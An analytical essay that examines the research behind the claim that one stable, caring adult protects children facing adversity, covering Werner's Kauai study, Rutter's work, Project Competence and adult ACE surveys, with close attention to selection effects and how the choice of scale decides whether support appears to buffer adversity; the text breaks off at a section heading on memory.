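# One stable, caring adult as a protective factor for children in adversity

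## The claim and the terms it needs

On average, children who grow up with poverty, violence, neglect or a parent's addiction achieve less at school, fall ill more often as adults and commit more crimes than other children. A fair number still do well. Psychologists call this resilience, and since the 1950s they have tried to find out what resilient children have in common. The best-known answer is at least one stable, caring adult, who might be a parent, grandmother, neighbour or teacher.

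The claim goes back to the psychologist Emmy Werner, whose study followed children on the Hawaiian island of Kauai into adulthood. According to *The Role of Informal Mentors in Promoting Resilience of Latino/a Late Adolescents*, affectionate bonds with neighbours, relatives and teachers kept turning up in the lives of her resilient participants, and researchers have since kept such bonds on a "short list" of factors that may help. The most familiar version of the claim is bolder. It comes from Harvard University's Center on the Developing Child, which presents early childhood research in a form policymakers can use, and the National Scientific Council on the Developing Child, a panel of paediatricians, neuroscientists and psychologists that works with the centre.

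People who build AI language models face a similar question. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text of very mixed quality (pretraining), then train it on a much smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). They would like to know whether a little good material can outweigh a lot of bad, and the caring adult looks like a precedent.

### How the wording shifted

The council's first working paper, *Young Children Develop in an Environment of Relationships* (2004), dealt mostly with young children in general. The council wrote that relationships are the "active ingredients" of the environment's influence on development, and it quoted the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner: "Somebody's got to be crazy about that kid." It said that small children benefit from secure ties with several caregivers at once and are harmed by repeatedly losing familiar ones. It did not yet single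 out one adult as what protects a child in adversity.

The sentence that people now quote appeared eleven years later in the council's Working Paper 13, *Supportive Relationships and Active Skill-Building Strengthen the Foundations of Resilience* (2015). The council reviewed research on hardships including poverty, war, recurrent violence, chronic neglect and a parent's drug use or mental illness. Whatever the hardship, it wrote, "the single most common finding" about children who do well is a lasting, committed relationship with at least one supportive adult, inside or outside the family.

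That sentence has no footnote, in a paper with eighty numbered references. The council cites the main resilience researchers elsewhere, including Werner, so the sentence presumably summarizes their work. But readers cannot check it as a count, because the council does not say which studies it counted or how often they reported something else. Four pages later, the council lists the relationship first among four factors, alongside a sense of mastery over one's own life, planning and self-control skills, and a supportive faith or cultural tradition. The paragraph introducing the list cites two works by the psychologist Ann Masten, one written with colleagues, but the item on relationships has no reference of its own.

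Other versions from the same year make stronger claims. *The Science of Resilience*, a two-page brief that the centre published in May 2015, replaces "finding" with "factor", applies it "no matter the source of hardship", and calls the relationship "the active ingredient in building resilience", which is a causal claim. The council's web page for Working Paper 13 drops the words "most common" and states without qualification that children who do well despite serious hardship have had such a relationship. Walsh (2015), in a news article for the Harvard Graduate School of Education that shares the brief's title, extends the claim to "every child who winds up doing well". She credits the council's report, but the council had not claimed this. Its "most common" finding allows for children who do well without such a relationship, and a single such child would make Walsh's statement false.

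By 2021 the centre had settled on a claim close to the original, calling the relationship "the most common protective factor" for children and teenagers who overcome serious hardship (*3 Principles to Improve Outcomes for Children and Families*, 2021).

The council never wrote that one good adult is enough, though many people have taken all this to mean that. Its 2015 paper includes a much less quoted sentence saying that neither a child's own traits nor the social environment is likely to suffice alone under prolonged toxic stress (the council's term for a stress response that stays switched on until it does damage). The council also warned there that children rarely get through extreme adversity such as genocide or famine unharmed, whatever relationships they have. In *Finding the Balance* (2026), Working Paper 18, it moved the point to the first page, writing that "personal relationships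 alone are not enough." It argued that parents who lack money, safe housing or decent work have less attention to give, and that nurturing cannot remove the sources of the trouble. As evidence that place matters too, it cited a study of families who all had low socioeconomic status. The children in neighbourhoods with few opportunities started kindergarten with raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and the children in better neighbourhoods did not. This comparison is suggestive at best, since poor families who manage to live in a better neighbourhood may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

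In the 2026 paper, supportive caregiving still "ranks among the top protective factors", and the council later calls a stable, nurturing relationship with at least one adult caregiver "the most important protective factor" for healthy development. If anything, this is a stronger claim than the earlier "most common". The council moved from a claim about how often the factor occurs to one about how much effect it has, without giving a figure for either.

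### What the words mean

Resilience is the hardest of the terms to define. The council's 2015 paper lists seven definitions from different fields, some of which make it a capacity of the person, some a process and some an outcome. Researchers can observe only the outcome directly, so the workable definition is doing well, by a stated measure, despite serious adversity. The choice of measure can change who counts as resilient. Working Paper 18 describes a study of Black and Hispanic young people, some only eight years old, who lived in serious economic hardship. Those who strove hardest had better mental health but worse heart and metabolic health, and those who did not strive in this way showed the reverse.

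A researcher can also make the claim true by accident. The council wrote in 2015 that supportive relationships, skill-building and positive experiences together form the foundations of what people call resilience. If the measure of resilience includes supportive relationships, then resilient children have them by definition, and the finding is empty. Resilience has to be measured by something else, such as school results, arrests, depression or blood pressure.

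Researchers often measure adversity with a checklist of adverse childhood experiences, or ACEs, which covers abuse, neglect and household problems such as domestic violence, addiction or a parent in prison. The score is the number of these that a person went through before the age of 18. Higher scores are associated with more illness across groups, but the score is a poor guide to any one person's health. According to the council's 2026 paper, a high score predicts an individual's stress-related illness in adulthood no better than chance. The paper also notes that the score leaves out how severe each experience was and at what age it came, so two people with a score of four may have had very different childhoods.

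A caring adult is a parent, relative, teacher, neighbour or other adult who gives a child steady, supportive attention. Studies differ on whether parents count. *Adult support during childhood*, which surveyed adults about their childhoods, used the standard of an "always-available trusted adult", which is demanding but which a parent could meet. The affectionate bonds Werner described were with people outside the immediate family. If parents count, most children have a caring adult, and the claim is close to the idea that children in adversity do better with a good parent, which few people would dispute. If only people outside the immediate family count, the claim is that someone else can make up for what the parents do not give, which is much more interesting and less obvious.

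A natural mentor is a supportive adult, other than a parent, whom the child came to know without a programme, such as an aunt or a football coach. An assigned mentor is an adult whom a programme matched to the child. Nearly all the stories behind the claim concern parents and natural mentors, but a government or charity can mostly supply only assigned mentors.

### Common, large and buffering

People treat at least three claims about the caring adult as one, though each could be true without the others: that resilient children often had such an adult, that having one makes a large difference, and that it makes a bigger difference for the children who are worst off.

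Take frequency. Suppose that in some very poor district 800 of every 1,000 children have a caring adult, and that the adult makes no difference whatever. Then 80% of the children who do well will have had a caring adult, and a researcher who interviews only those children will come away impressed. Now suppose instead that the adult halves the risk of serious problems, from 60% to 30%. Of the 640 children who do well, 560 had the adult, or 87.5%. So the observation that resilient children nearly always had someone hardly separates a useless adult from a very effective one. The children who did badly are more informative: 80% of them had a caring adult if the adult is useless, and 67% if the adult halves the risk. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to ask about them too. (In the example where the adult helps, 80 children do well with no such adult, so "every child" would be wrong even there.)

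Researchers measure the size of a difference between groups in several ways. The risk ratio is the share of children with problems in one group divided by the share in the other. The gap is one share minus the other. The odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other, where the odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. When the outcome is a score rather than a yes or no, researchers usually use the effect size, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

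None of these shows by itself that the adult caused the difference. The main worry in this literature is selection, meaning that children who would have done well anyway may be more likely to have a caring adult. Suppose that easy, likeable children in the poor district have a 30% risk of serious problems and difficult children a 60% risk, with or without an adult, and that teachers and neighbours take only to the likeable ones. The data would look exactly as if the adult had halved the risk. Such selection is plausible. The council itself wrote in 2015 that children who do well typically have both an inborn resistance to adversity and strong ties to adults. It took this as a sign that biology and environment work together, which may be right, but selection would produce the same pattern. Hardship can also drive caring adults away. In *Adult support during childhood*, the share of people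 who had an always-available trusted adult fell as the number of ACEs rose, so a child without such an adult already has, on average, more to cope with.

A factor buffers against adversity if it helps children more when adversity is greater. It has a general benefit if it helps by a similar amount whether children face little adversity or much. *Resilience in Children* calls factors that help at any level of risk "promotive" and reserves "protective" for those that help more when adversity is high. *Resilience as a dynamic process among military recruits* makes the same distinction in statistical terms, as main effects and moderating effects. Many writers use "promotive" and "protective" interchangeably, as *Providing Buffers, Solving Barriers* points out, and "protective factor" is now a loose name for anything associated with doing well despite adversity. Some factors may be both promotive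 and protective. *Resilience in Children* gives the example of good parenting, which is associated with better development at every level of risk and seems to matter more under threat.

Harvard's material mixes the two ideas, buffering and general benefit. Its text says that relationships "buffer" children, but its illustration is a seesaw, with hardship on one end, good experiences on the other, and a pivot whose starting position represents the child's inborn disposition. A weight in a given place on a seesaw pushes down equally hard however much is on the other end, so the picture shows general benefit. *Syrian Refugee Youth Resettled in Norway* connects the image of scales with this additive kind of resilience, in which good things offset bad ones but have no special effect under pressure.

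Data can settle whether an adult buffers a child against adversity only after someone has chosen a scale for measuring the effect. The example below uses invented figures and is set up so that the adult causes the difference in outcomes, which excludes selection.

| | Problems with a caring adult | Problems without | Risk ratio | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low adversity | 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 points | 2.25 |
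| High adversity | 30% | 60% | 2 | 30 points | 3.5 |

The same data can show either a general benefit or buffering, depending on how a researcher compares the risks. Going without the adult doubles the risk of problems at both levels of adversity, from 10% to 20% at low adversity and from 30% to 60% at high adversity, so a researcher who uses risk ratios will report a general benefit. One who subtracts the risks will report buffering, because the adult spares 10 children in every hundred at low adversity and 30 at high adversity. Odds ratios also point to buffering, though less strongly. The odds ratio is 2.25 at low adversity (odds of 0.25 without the adult and 0.11 with one) and 3.5 at high adversity (1.5 and 0.43).

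The measures disagree more if 40% of the high-adversity children with an adult have problems instead of 30%. The odds ratio is then 2.25 at both levels of adversity, which indicates a general benefit. The difference in risk is still larger at high adversity, 20 percentage points against 10, which indicates buffering. But the risk ratio falls from 2 at low adversity to 1.5 at high adversity, so on that scale the adult helps less when adversity is high.

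The choice of measure matters because surveys with yes-or-no outcomes very often report odds ratios, and a reader who sees "no buffering" in such a paper may think it does not matter where the help goes. The gap is the more useful number for a charity with a hundred adults to place. In the table, those adults prevent problems in 10 children if they go to families with little adversity and in 30 if they go to families with a lot. A psychologist who wants to know whether a caring adult does something different for a child under severe strain should be more cautious about treating the gap as proof, since it can widen simply because there are more problems to prevent.

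## Studies that followed children into adulthood

From 1955, Emmy Werner and a team of paediatricians, psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers followed all 698 children born on the island of Kauai that year, assessing them around birth and at ages 1, 2, 10, 18 and 32. They recorded much of what they knew about each child's early care before anyone could tell how the child would turn out, whereas stories about caring adults usually start from a successful grown-up and work backwards.

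### The 72 children who did well

Werner (1993), in *Risk, resilience, and recovery*, classed 201 of the children as high-risk. They came from poor families, had suffered moderate to severe stress around birth, and lived with constant family conflict or a parent's alcoholism or mental illness. Each had faced at least four such risks by age 2. About two thirds developed serious learning or behaviour problems by age 10, and had mental health problems, a delinquency record or a teenage pregnancy by 18. The other 72 had no serious learning or behaviour problems at any point. Judging from community records and interviews in their last year of high school, they were succeeding at school and managing well at home.

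Werner described the caring adult twice. Early in the article she wrote that all the resilient children "had the opportunity to establish a close bond" in infancy with at least one caregiver who gave them plenty of positive attention. Near the end she wrote that all of them had at least one person who accepted them unconditionally, and that most formed such a bond early in life, with a parent or else with a grandparent, aunt or uncle. Some of the 72 may not have had a close bond in infancy, since the first description refers only to the opportunity to form one and the second implies that some children found their person later. That person was not always an adult, because Werner's substitute parents included older brothers and sisters.

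### The missing count

As in the invented district, we need to know how many of the children who did badly also had a close bond, and Werner did not report that number for these 129 in the article. The table uses three possible numbers and assumes, for the sake of the arithmetic, that all 72 resilient children had the bond.

| Bonded children among the 129 who did badly | All bonded children | Share of bonded children who did well | Unbonded children who did well |
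|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 100% | 0 of 129 |
| 90 | 162 | 44% | 0 of 39 |
| 129 | 201 | 36% | there are none |

Werner's statement about the 72 children who did well would be true whether none, 90 or all of the 129 who did badly had a bond. If none did, the bond perfectly separates the two groups. If 90 did, no child did well without a bond, but more than half of the children with one did badly. If all did, 36% is the success rate for high-risk children on Kauai, and the bond does not help explain who did well.

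Werner's finding that all 72 resilient children had a bond could be due to chance. If only four of the 201 children had lacked a bond and bonds made no difference, all four would have done badly about one time in six, and every resilient child would still have had a bond. If 39 had lacked one, chance would practically never produce the same result. The finding could therefore be strong evidence of an association or hardly any, depending on how many children lacked a bond.

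In *Vulnerable but Invincible*, Werner and her co-author Ruth Smith, a clinical psychologist on Kauai, compared the resilient children with high-risk peers of the same age and sex who had developed serious problems. *Resilience in Development*, Luthar's review of five decades of research, lists what distinguished the resilient children: affectionate ties with the family, informal support outside the home, and traits such as sociability. This makes the bottom row of the table unlikely, because a tie that every child had could not have distinguished the two groups. But the list doesn't show how large the differences were.

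In her 1993 article, Werner compared those of the cohort's 103 juvenile delinquents who went on to adult crime with those who committed no offences in early adulthood. Among those who stopped, one in four had grown up in a home where a parent was absent for long periods because of separation, desertion or divorce. Among those who went on to adult crime, five out of six had a parent who was absent for long periods during their teens. The odds ratio is large, at about 15 (odds of 5 against odds of one third), but there were at most about 25 persistent offenders, since three quarters of the male delinquents and 90% of the female ones avoided arrest as adults. Parents and teachers had also described those who committed most of the adult crimes as troublesome at the age of 10. In addition, a parent's absence does not necessarily mean that a child lacked a caring adult. Werner noted that parents,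 grandparents or aunts took a more active part in the rehabilitation of the delinquents who stopped, but relatives may find it easier to help a teenager who is already showing signs of stopping.

### Easy babies

The 72 resilient children differed from the others in many ways besides their bonds. Caregivers described them at age 1 as very active, and more often described the girls as cuddly and the boys as good-natured. They also had fewer eating and sleeping habits that upset their parents. At 20 months, paediatricians and psychologists who examined them independently found them more advanced in communication, movement and looking after themselves. Most came from families with four or fewer children. In elementary school they reasoned and read better than the children who later had problems. *Vulnerability and Resiliency in Children at Risk of Delinquency* (Werner, 1987) describes competence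 in reading and writing standard English as a major help to resilient young people. *Some at-risk kids do OK .... Why?* (Creamer, 2006), a newspaper article about Werner's work, lists more than twenty elements of resilience, including a close bond with the main caregiver.

Werner studied how these factors fit together using path analysis, a statistical method that estimates a whole chain of links at once, for example from a baby's temperament to the support the child gets, then to school results and then to adult life. She found that temperament came before support. Active, sociable babies without distressing sleeping and feeding habits drew more positive responses from their mothers at age 1 and from other caregivers by age 2. In middle childhood they relied on a wider network of caring adults, inside and outside the family. Difficult babies tended to have more behaviour problems at age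 10, and then had fewer sources of emotional support as teenagers. Children who did well at school at 10 attracted more help in adolescence from teachers, friends and relatives.

Werner found in her own data the kind of selection that the twin and matched studies are meant to address. She wrote that the children's dispositions led them "to select or construct environments" that then reinforced those dispositions, so whether a child had caring adults depended partly on the child.

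According to Werner, parental competence and support in the childhood home were modestly linked to how well people were doing as adults. They had less direct impact than the person's own competence, self-esteem, sense of control over life and temperament. But support may also have helped indirectly, by strengthening some of those qualities. Suppose, with invented figures, that one step more support in childhood raises school competence by 0.4 of a step, and that one step more competence raises adult adaptation by 0.5. Support then adds 0.2 through competence. If its direct effect on adult adaptation is 0.1, the total effect is 0.3, and the direct effect is only a third of it. Consistent with the link between support and school competence in this example, Werner found that children whose parents interacted positively with them as infants and toddlers did better at school at age 10.

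The opposite error is possible too. If an easy temperament brings a child both more support and better school results, then part of the 0.4 in the example is due to temperament rather than the adults. How well a path analysis can correct for this depends on how well the researchers measured temperament, and some of their measures were a caregiver's description of a one-year-old.

Werner also found that outside support tended to make more difference for high-risk men, and personal qualities more difference for high-risk women. Three predictors of a good adult life that worked better for boys than for girls directly involved adults: the emotional support the family gave between ages 2 and 10, the number of adults outside the household whom the child liked to spend time with, and, in late adolescence, a teacher who served as a mentor or role model. One of the best predictors for girls also involved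 an adult, a mother who had finished high school and had a steady job. The article gives no coefficients for these results (Werner refers readers to an appendix of her 1992 book with Smith), and splitting 201 people by sex leaves small groups. I would therefore treat the difference between men and women as a lead for later research, not as a basis for planning programmes.

The path analysis cannot show buffering either. Werner reported these links for high-risk children, and to test for buffering she would have had to compare them with the same links for children with few risks.

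### After the age of 18

The division into 72 and 129 was made at age 18. By age 32, according to Werner, most of the high-risk group had become competent and caring adults. Only a minority of the people in the cohort who had serious mental health problems in their teens still needed mental health services. Nearly half of these men and two thirds of these women said that their spouse had helped them most with difficulties in adult life. Others in the high-risk group improved their lives through community college, the armed forces or a church. A supportive person who enters someone's life in adulthood may therefore still help, though people who are already recovering may also find it easier to marry a supportive spouse.

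Werner's team reached 88% of the resilient children at age 32. All but two, both children of depressed mothers, matched low-risk children from more secure homes in education and career. But 55% of the men and 41% of the women had stress-related complaints such as migraines and backaches, and Werner noticed a certain aloofness in their relationships. Luthar reports a similar pattern in research on alcoholics' children. Those who showed little outward disturbance as preschoolers still behaved well several years later, but they had as many symptoms of inner distress as the children who had been the most troubled at the start. Researchers who measure only arrests and school results will count such people as successes.

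Werner's university, UC Davis, has described her results in two rather different ways. *How Children Beat the Odds*, its short notice about the 1992 book, said that at least one competent person who accepted the child unconditionally "can make a critical difference". When Werner and Smith published their findings on the participants at age 40, the university quoted Werner on a chain of protective factors with "many links" and listed a healthy body, intelligence and psychological stability alongside emotional support. The second description is much closer to the path analysis.

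### Rutter's children with one good parent

The British child psychiatrist Michael Rutter studied families in which the parents themselves were the source of the adversity. His best-known finding on this subject is that children in quarrelsome, unhappy homes were less likely to develop conduct problems if they had a good relationship with one parent than if they had a good relationship with neither. This is a better kind of evidence than the 72 children of Kauai, because Rutter compared children with and without such a relationship who were living under the same kind of strain.

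The finding comes from Rutter's research on the children of psychiatric patients in London. Rutter and his colleague David Quinton described the four-year study in *Parental psychiatric disorder* (1984). They took a representative sample of patients from one inner London borough who had children under 15 at home. Every year they interviewed the patients and their spouses in detail, and collected teachers' questionnaires on all the school-age children in these families and on classmates of the same age and sex. Compared with a control group from the general population, the patients' families had far more discord, and the spouses were more likely to have a psychiatric disorder themselves. The disorder and the marital discord both tended to last through the four years, particularly if the parent had a personality disorder.

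So the children who most needed a second, healthier parent were less likely to have one.

Rutter's comparison has the same problem as Werner's, and I think it is worse here. A mother under great strain may stay warm towards a son who behaves well and lose patience with one who steals and fights. The first son's good behaviour would then have caused the good relationship. Repeated measurement can help if researchers check whether warmth in one year predicts behaviour in the next among children who initially behaved equally well. The comparison also covers only discordant homes, so it shows a benefit under adversity but not whether the relationship buffers children against adversity or helps all children equally. Adding harmonious homes would be of limited help, because few children there have a bad relationship with both parents.

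Luthar describes one result from a 1987 paper by Rutter that fits the pattern of buffering. Having a supportive spouse was more strongly related to good parenting among women who had spent time in institutions than among other mothers. Because these were husbands supporting grown women, the result is only weak evidence of what a grandmother or teacher does for a ten-year-old. Women who married supportive men may also have been coping better beforehand. Unlike the path analysis, though, this study had a comparison group with little early adversity.

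### Project Competence

In Project Competence, the University of Minnesota psychologists Norman Garmezy, Ann Masten and Auke Tellegen studied competence in children who had been through stressful life events. Luthar credits the influence of their 1984 report to its concepts and methods, which scores of later researchers copied. Garmezy had come to the subject through children of people with schizophrenia. Some of these children were surprisingly healthy, and he wanted to know why, though other scientists had dismissed such children as atypical.

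Its main contribution to the question of the caring adult is a way of asking it. Werner drew a line at four risk factors and another line between doing well and doing badly. The alternative is to give every child a score for adversity, a score for support and a score for competence, and fit an equation to all of them:

competence = a + b × support − c × adversity + d × (support × adversity)

Here *b* is the effect of support when adversity is zero, *c* is the effect of adversity when support is zero, and *d* shows whether the effect of support changes as adversity rises. If *b* is positive and *d* is zero, support has a general benefit. If *d* is positive, support buffers children against adversity, and if *d* is negative, the benefit of support shrinks as adversity rises. Garmezy, Masten and Tellegen examined interactions of this kind in 1984, well before most of the field did.

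Scoring adversity and competence takes some judgement. Masten and colleagues, including Tellegen, later made an adversity score by putting several risk scales into common units and adding them up. Luthar points out that such a sum usually explains more of how children turn out than any single risk does, but does not show which risk causes the harm. She also wants several measures of competence, because a teenager can be popular with classmates while failing at school.

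### Recent tests of support against adversity

Some recent cohort studies examine mediation, which resembles buffering but is different. *The role of social support in reducing the long-term burden* (Buchanan, Newton-Howes and colleagues, 2024) examined how far social support mediates the link between accumulated childhood adversity and adult internalising disorders, such as depression and anxiety. It used data from the Christchurch Health and Development Study, which has followed a representative group of people born in that New Zealand city in 1977. Mediation would mean that a hard childhood leaves people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on, and that this lack of support contributes to their illness. Support can be an important mediator even if it helps people with hard childhoods no more than it helps anyone else.

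Buchanan's group reviewed longitudinal studies and found that social support and education were the most common protective factors after accumulated childhood adversity. *Editorial perspective* (2024) notes that the reviewers looked only at mediators, although a protective factor can also be present during the adversity and change its effect.

Researchers who follow children from infancy can observe the relationship directly. In *What accounts for multifinality of the pathways from family ecological adversity* (2025), researchers measured family adversity when the child was 7 months old, attachment to each parent at 15 months, and conduct at five and a half years. "Multifinality" means that children who start in similar circumstances end up differently, and attachment is the bond through which a small child seeks comfort and safety from a caregiver. Children with more secure attachments to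 either parent broke fewer rules at five and a half, and their mothers reported less aggressive and disruptive behaviour. But children from families with more adversity were also less securely attached to both mothers and fathers, so a simple correlation between security and good conduct mixes the effect of the bond with the effect of an easier start. The follow-up also ends too early to measure adult outcomes such as education, employment or arrests.

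*Childhood Family Support as a Protective Factor for Adult Mental Health* (2026) provides the kind of direct test needed for the Minnesota equation. Family support in childhood was associated with less distress in adulthood (coefficient −0.17), and childhood adversity with more (0.13). The interaction between them was positive (0.07, p = 0.011), so the association between support and lower distress weakened as adversity rose.

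If all the scores are in standard deviations, one standard deviation more support goes with 0.17 less distress for someone with average adversity. The figure is 0.24 when adversity is one standard deviation below average and 0.10 when it is one above. The benefit at high adversity is less than half the benefit at low adversity, and if the trend stayed linear, it would disappear at about 2.4 standard deviations above average. The pattern was the same when childhood victimisation replaced general adversity (an interaction of 0.08, p = 0.004).

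Support still seems to have helped. On the same figures, a person with high adversity and high support (both one standard deviation above average) has distress 0.03 above the mean, compared with 0.23 for a person with high adversity and low support. But the overall pattern is the reverse of buffering, in which support helps most when adversity is high. If the adults described their childhoods from memory, their present distress may have affected how much support and adversity they remembered.

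Another possible explanation is that the support and the harm came from the same people. A family that both hurts and comforts a child may protect the child less than its support score suggests, and that score does not include help from a neighbour or teacher who had no part in the harm.

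## Surveys that ask adults about their childhood

Following children for thirty years is slow and expensive, so many researchers ask adults about their childhoods instead. A survey can reach thousands of people in a few months. Some will be doing badly and some will have had no caring adult, which allows the comparison missing from Werner's article. But people describe their childhood and their present state in the same interview, and researchers usually have to take their word for both.

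### One question put to 7,047 adults

*Does continuous trusted adult support in childhood impart life-course resilience* (Bellis, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2017) is based on home interviews with 7,047 people aged 18 to 69 in Wales and three areas of England. About 60% of the eligible households that interviewers reached took part. The interviewers asked about nine kinds of adverse childhood experience (ACE): physical, verbal and sexual abuse, parental separation, domestic violence, and living with someone who was mentally ill, abused alcohol, abused drugs or went to prison. They also asked whether, before the age of 18, there had been an adult "who you could trust and talk to about any personal problems". Only people who always had such an adult counted as supported. This was 46.4% of the whole sample, 50.9% of people with no ACEs and 23.4% of people with four or more.

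The researchers sorted respondents into eight groups by ACE count and support, and compared each group's odds of a bad outcome with the odds for people who had support and no ACEs. They adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, region and the deprivation of the area where the person now lived.

For low mental well-being, meaning a score in roughly the bottom sixth on a seven-item questionnaire, the odds ratio was 8.32 for people with four or more ACEs and no support, and 3.27 for people with four or more ACEs who had support. Both odds ratios use the same comparison group, so dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio for lacking support among people with four or more ACEs, 8.32 / 3.27 = 2.54. The table applies this calculation to all the outcomes.

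| Odds ratio for lacking support | No ACEs | One | Two or three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mental well-being | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.06 | 2.54 |
| Two or more health-harming behaviours | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.50 | 3.58 |
| Very little fruit and veg | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.12 | 2.94 |
| Daily smoking | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| Weekly heavy drinking | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.69 | 1.60 |

On the odds scale, support shows a general benefit for well-being. People without it had about two and a half times the odds of low well-being whether they had no ACEs or at least four. The benefit for smoking is also general, but small. Support looks like a buffer against having two or more health-harming behaviours (smoking, poor diet and heavy drinking), because lacking it made little difference to people with no ACEs and a large difference to people with four or more.

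Bellis and colleagues did not report a test of whether support and ACEs interact, and only about 170 people had both support and four or more ACEs. A rough calculation from their published confidence intervals suggests that the buffering for multiple behaviours is not due to chance. The odds ratio at four or more ACEs is about 3.1 times the one at no ACEs, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.4. For well-being, the same comparison gives 1.04, with a range of about 0.6 to 1.8, so the survey could have missed a moderate buffering effect.

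The researchers also estimated how common each outcome would be among people with four or more ACEs in the poorest fifth of areas.

| Four or more ACEs, poorest areas | With support | Without support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mental well-being | 23.9% | 44.4% | 20.5 points |
| Two or more health-harming behaviours | 7.1% | 21.5% | 14.4 points |
| Daily smoking | 41.8% | 47.9% | 6.1 points |

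Among people with no ACEs in the same areas, the published odds ratios imply that about 9% of those with support and 19% of those without it have low well-being. The gap is therefore about 10 percentage points at no ACEs and 20 at four or more, which is buffering on that scale. The odds ratio hardly changes between no ACEs and four or more, and the risk ratio falls slightly, from 2.2 to 1.9, so whether support appears to buffer adversity again depends on the scale.

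The paper's most dramatic figure is an odds ratio of 32 for having low well-being together with at least two harmful behaviours. It compares people with four or more ACEs and no support to people with support and no ACEs, so it combines the effects of adversity and lack of support. The odds ratio for people with four or more ACEs who had support was 4.71, so lacking support multiplied the odds in this group by about 6.8 (32.01 / 4.71). Both odds ratios have wide confidence intervals.

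The "four or more" category is broad. People with more ACEs are less likely to have had support, so the unsupported people in this group probably had more ACEs than the supported ones, which could make support look protective even if it wasn't. But this difference should also have raised the odds ratio for smoking, since smoking becomes much more common as ACEs increase, and that ratio was only 1.28. The difference is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 3.58.

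Another problem is that the list of ACEs left out neglect, so the people who scored zero may include some whose parents ignored them but never hit them or separated. Having nobody to talk to may itself be a sign of neglect, so part of the 2.44 may reflect an adversity that the survey didn't measure.

### Parents and other adults

Bellis's question did not identify the adult. His co-author Kathryn Ashton led a 2017 survey of 2,497 adults in Wales, reported in *Adult support during childhood*. Her team asked which of ten people had always been important sources of support. The list included mother, father, other relatives, teachers, sports coaches, neighbours and social workers. The team also asked about seven childhood resources, such as having a role model, supportive friends or a sense of belonging at school.

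People whose only supporters were adults other than their parents were generally no more likely to report these resources than people with no supporters. Their odds ratio for having a role model was 1.52 (confidence interval 0.94 to 2.48), compared with 2.22 for people whose only supporter was one parent and 7.37 for people supported by one parent and other adults. Other adults seem to have added a good deal to a parent's support without replacing it. This counts against the version of the claim in which an aunt or a teacher makes up for what the parents do not give.

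This is weak evidence against the idea, though. Several of the outcomes are themselves forms of support, and one is whether parents or caregivers knew a lot about the child, which an aunt who is not a caregiver can hardly improve. The interval for a role model also includes a worthwhile benefit. And a supportive parent may be the reason a child has other supportive adults, by choosing a good school or staying on speaking terms with the grandparents.

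The share of people who felt they belonged at school was 37.7% with no adult supporters, 55.3% with one, 71.2% with two, 78.5% with three and 88.9% with four or more. The second adult was associated with almost as large an increase as the first.

The survey also found much more support than Bellis had. In Ashton's sample, 77.5% always had a trusted adult, including 86.6% of people with no ACEs and 44.4% of those with four or more. Bellis's figure for Wales two years earlier was 43.7%. Both papers quote the question in identical words and describe their measure as support that was always available, but the interviewers may have offered different answer options, or the two teams may have grouped the answers differently. In both surveys, support was less common among people with more ACEs, but estimates that differ by more than 30 points in two years are of little use for judging how many children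 have a caring adult.

### Counting positive experiences

American researchers have tended to combine several positive childhood experiences into one score. Bethell, Jones and colleagues (2019) did this in *Positive Childhood Experiences and Adult Mental and Relational Health*, using a 2015 telephone survey of adults in Wisconsin. Their score has seven items: being able to talk to the family about feelings, the family standing by the child in hard times, enjoying community traditions, belonging in high school, having supportive friends, having at least two adults other than parents who took a genuine interest, and feeling safe with an adult at home. Only the last two are specifically about adults, and neither is about one adult outside the immediate family.

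Of the people who reported six or seven of these experiences, 12.6% had ever been diagnosed with depression or had recently had poor mental health on at least 14 days in a month, compared with 48.2% of those who reported two or fewer. After adjustment for ACEs and demographic differences, the odds ratio was 0.28. Without the adjustment for ACEs it was 0.19, so part of the apparent benefit of these experiences was due to lower exposure to ACEs.

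| ACEs | Poor mental health, 0–2 positive experiences | Poor mental health, 6–7 positive experiences | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 10.5% | 0.88 |
| One | 45.7% | 13.4% | 0.21 |
| Two or three | 53.3% | 16.0% | 0.18 |
| Four to eight | 59.7% | 20.7% | 0.23 |

Positive experiences made a large difference to people with at least one ACE, but the odds ratio did not improve with more ACEs. People with no ACEs seem to have gained nothing, which would be an odd kind of buffering, since it would begin with the first ACE and then stay constant. But only 106 people had no ACEs and two or fewer positive experiences, and 17 of them had poor mental health. The confidence interval for people with no ACEs runs from 0.42 to 1.87, and Bethell and colleagues acknowledged that the group was too small to rule out a benefit. Bellis's study, which had a larger sample and used a different measure,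 did find a benefit for well-being among people with no ACEs.

Sege, Swedo and colleagues (2024) describe *Prevalence of Positive Childhood Experiences Among Adults* as the largest American assessment. It pooled answers from 20,916 adults in Kansas, Montana, South Carolina and Wisconsin. Nearly a quarter of them came from the 2015 Wisconsin survey that Bethell used, so the two studies are not independent. In the pooled sample, 90.5% said an adult at home had made them feel safe and protected, and 71.8% had at least two other adults who took an interest in them. The 80% in the invented district was therefore plausible.

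Sege, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Positive Childhood Experiences and Adult Health and Opportunity Outcomes*, compared the same people's health and incomes. The difference was clearest for depression, which affected 45.3% of people with no positive experiences and 14.2% of people with six or seven. Among people with one or two, 41.4% had depression, a difference from 45.3% that could be due to chance. They also smoked about as much as people with none, but reported better physical health and higher incomes. If one or two good experiences could make up for a mostly poor childhood, one would expect a larger improvement in this group, although a count of experiences doesn't measure how good each one was.

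The researchers valued the disease that positive experiences might prevent in the four states at $215.9 billion a year. Almost all of this is the value of additional healthy life, at $540,000 per healthy year, and only $3.1 billion is medical spending. The estimate treats the associations as causal. The analysis left out ACEs, so it cannot test whether positive experiences reduce the harm from ACEs, or separate the effect of a caring family from the effect of not having a violent one.

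### How memory can distort the results

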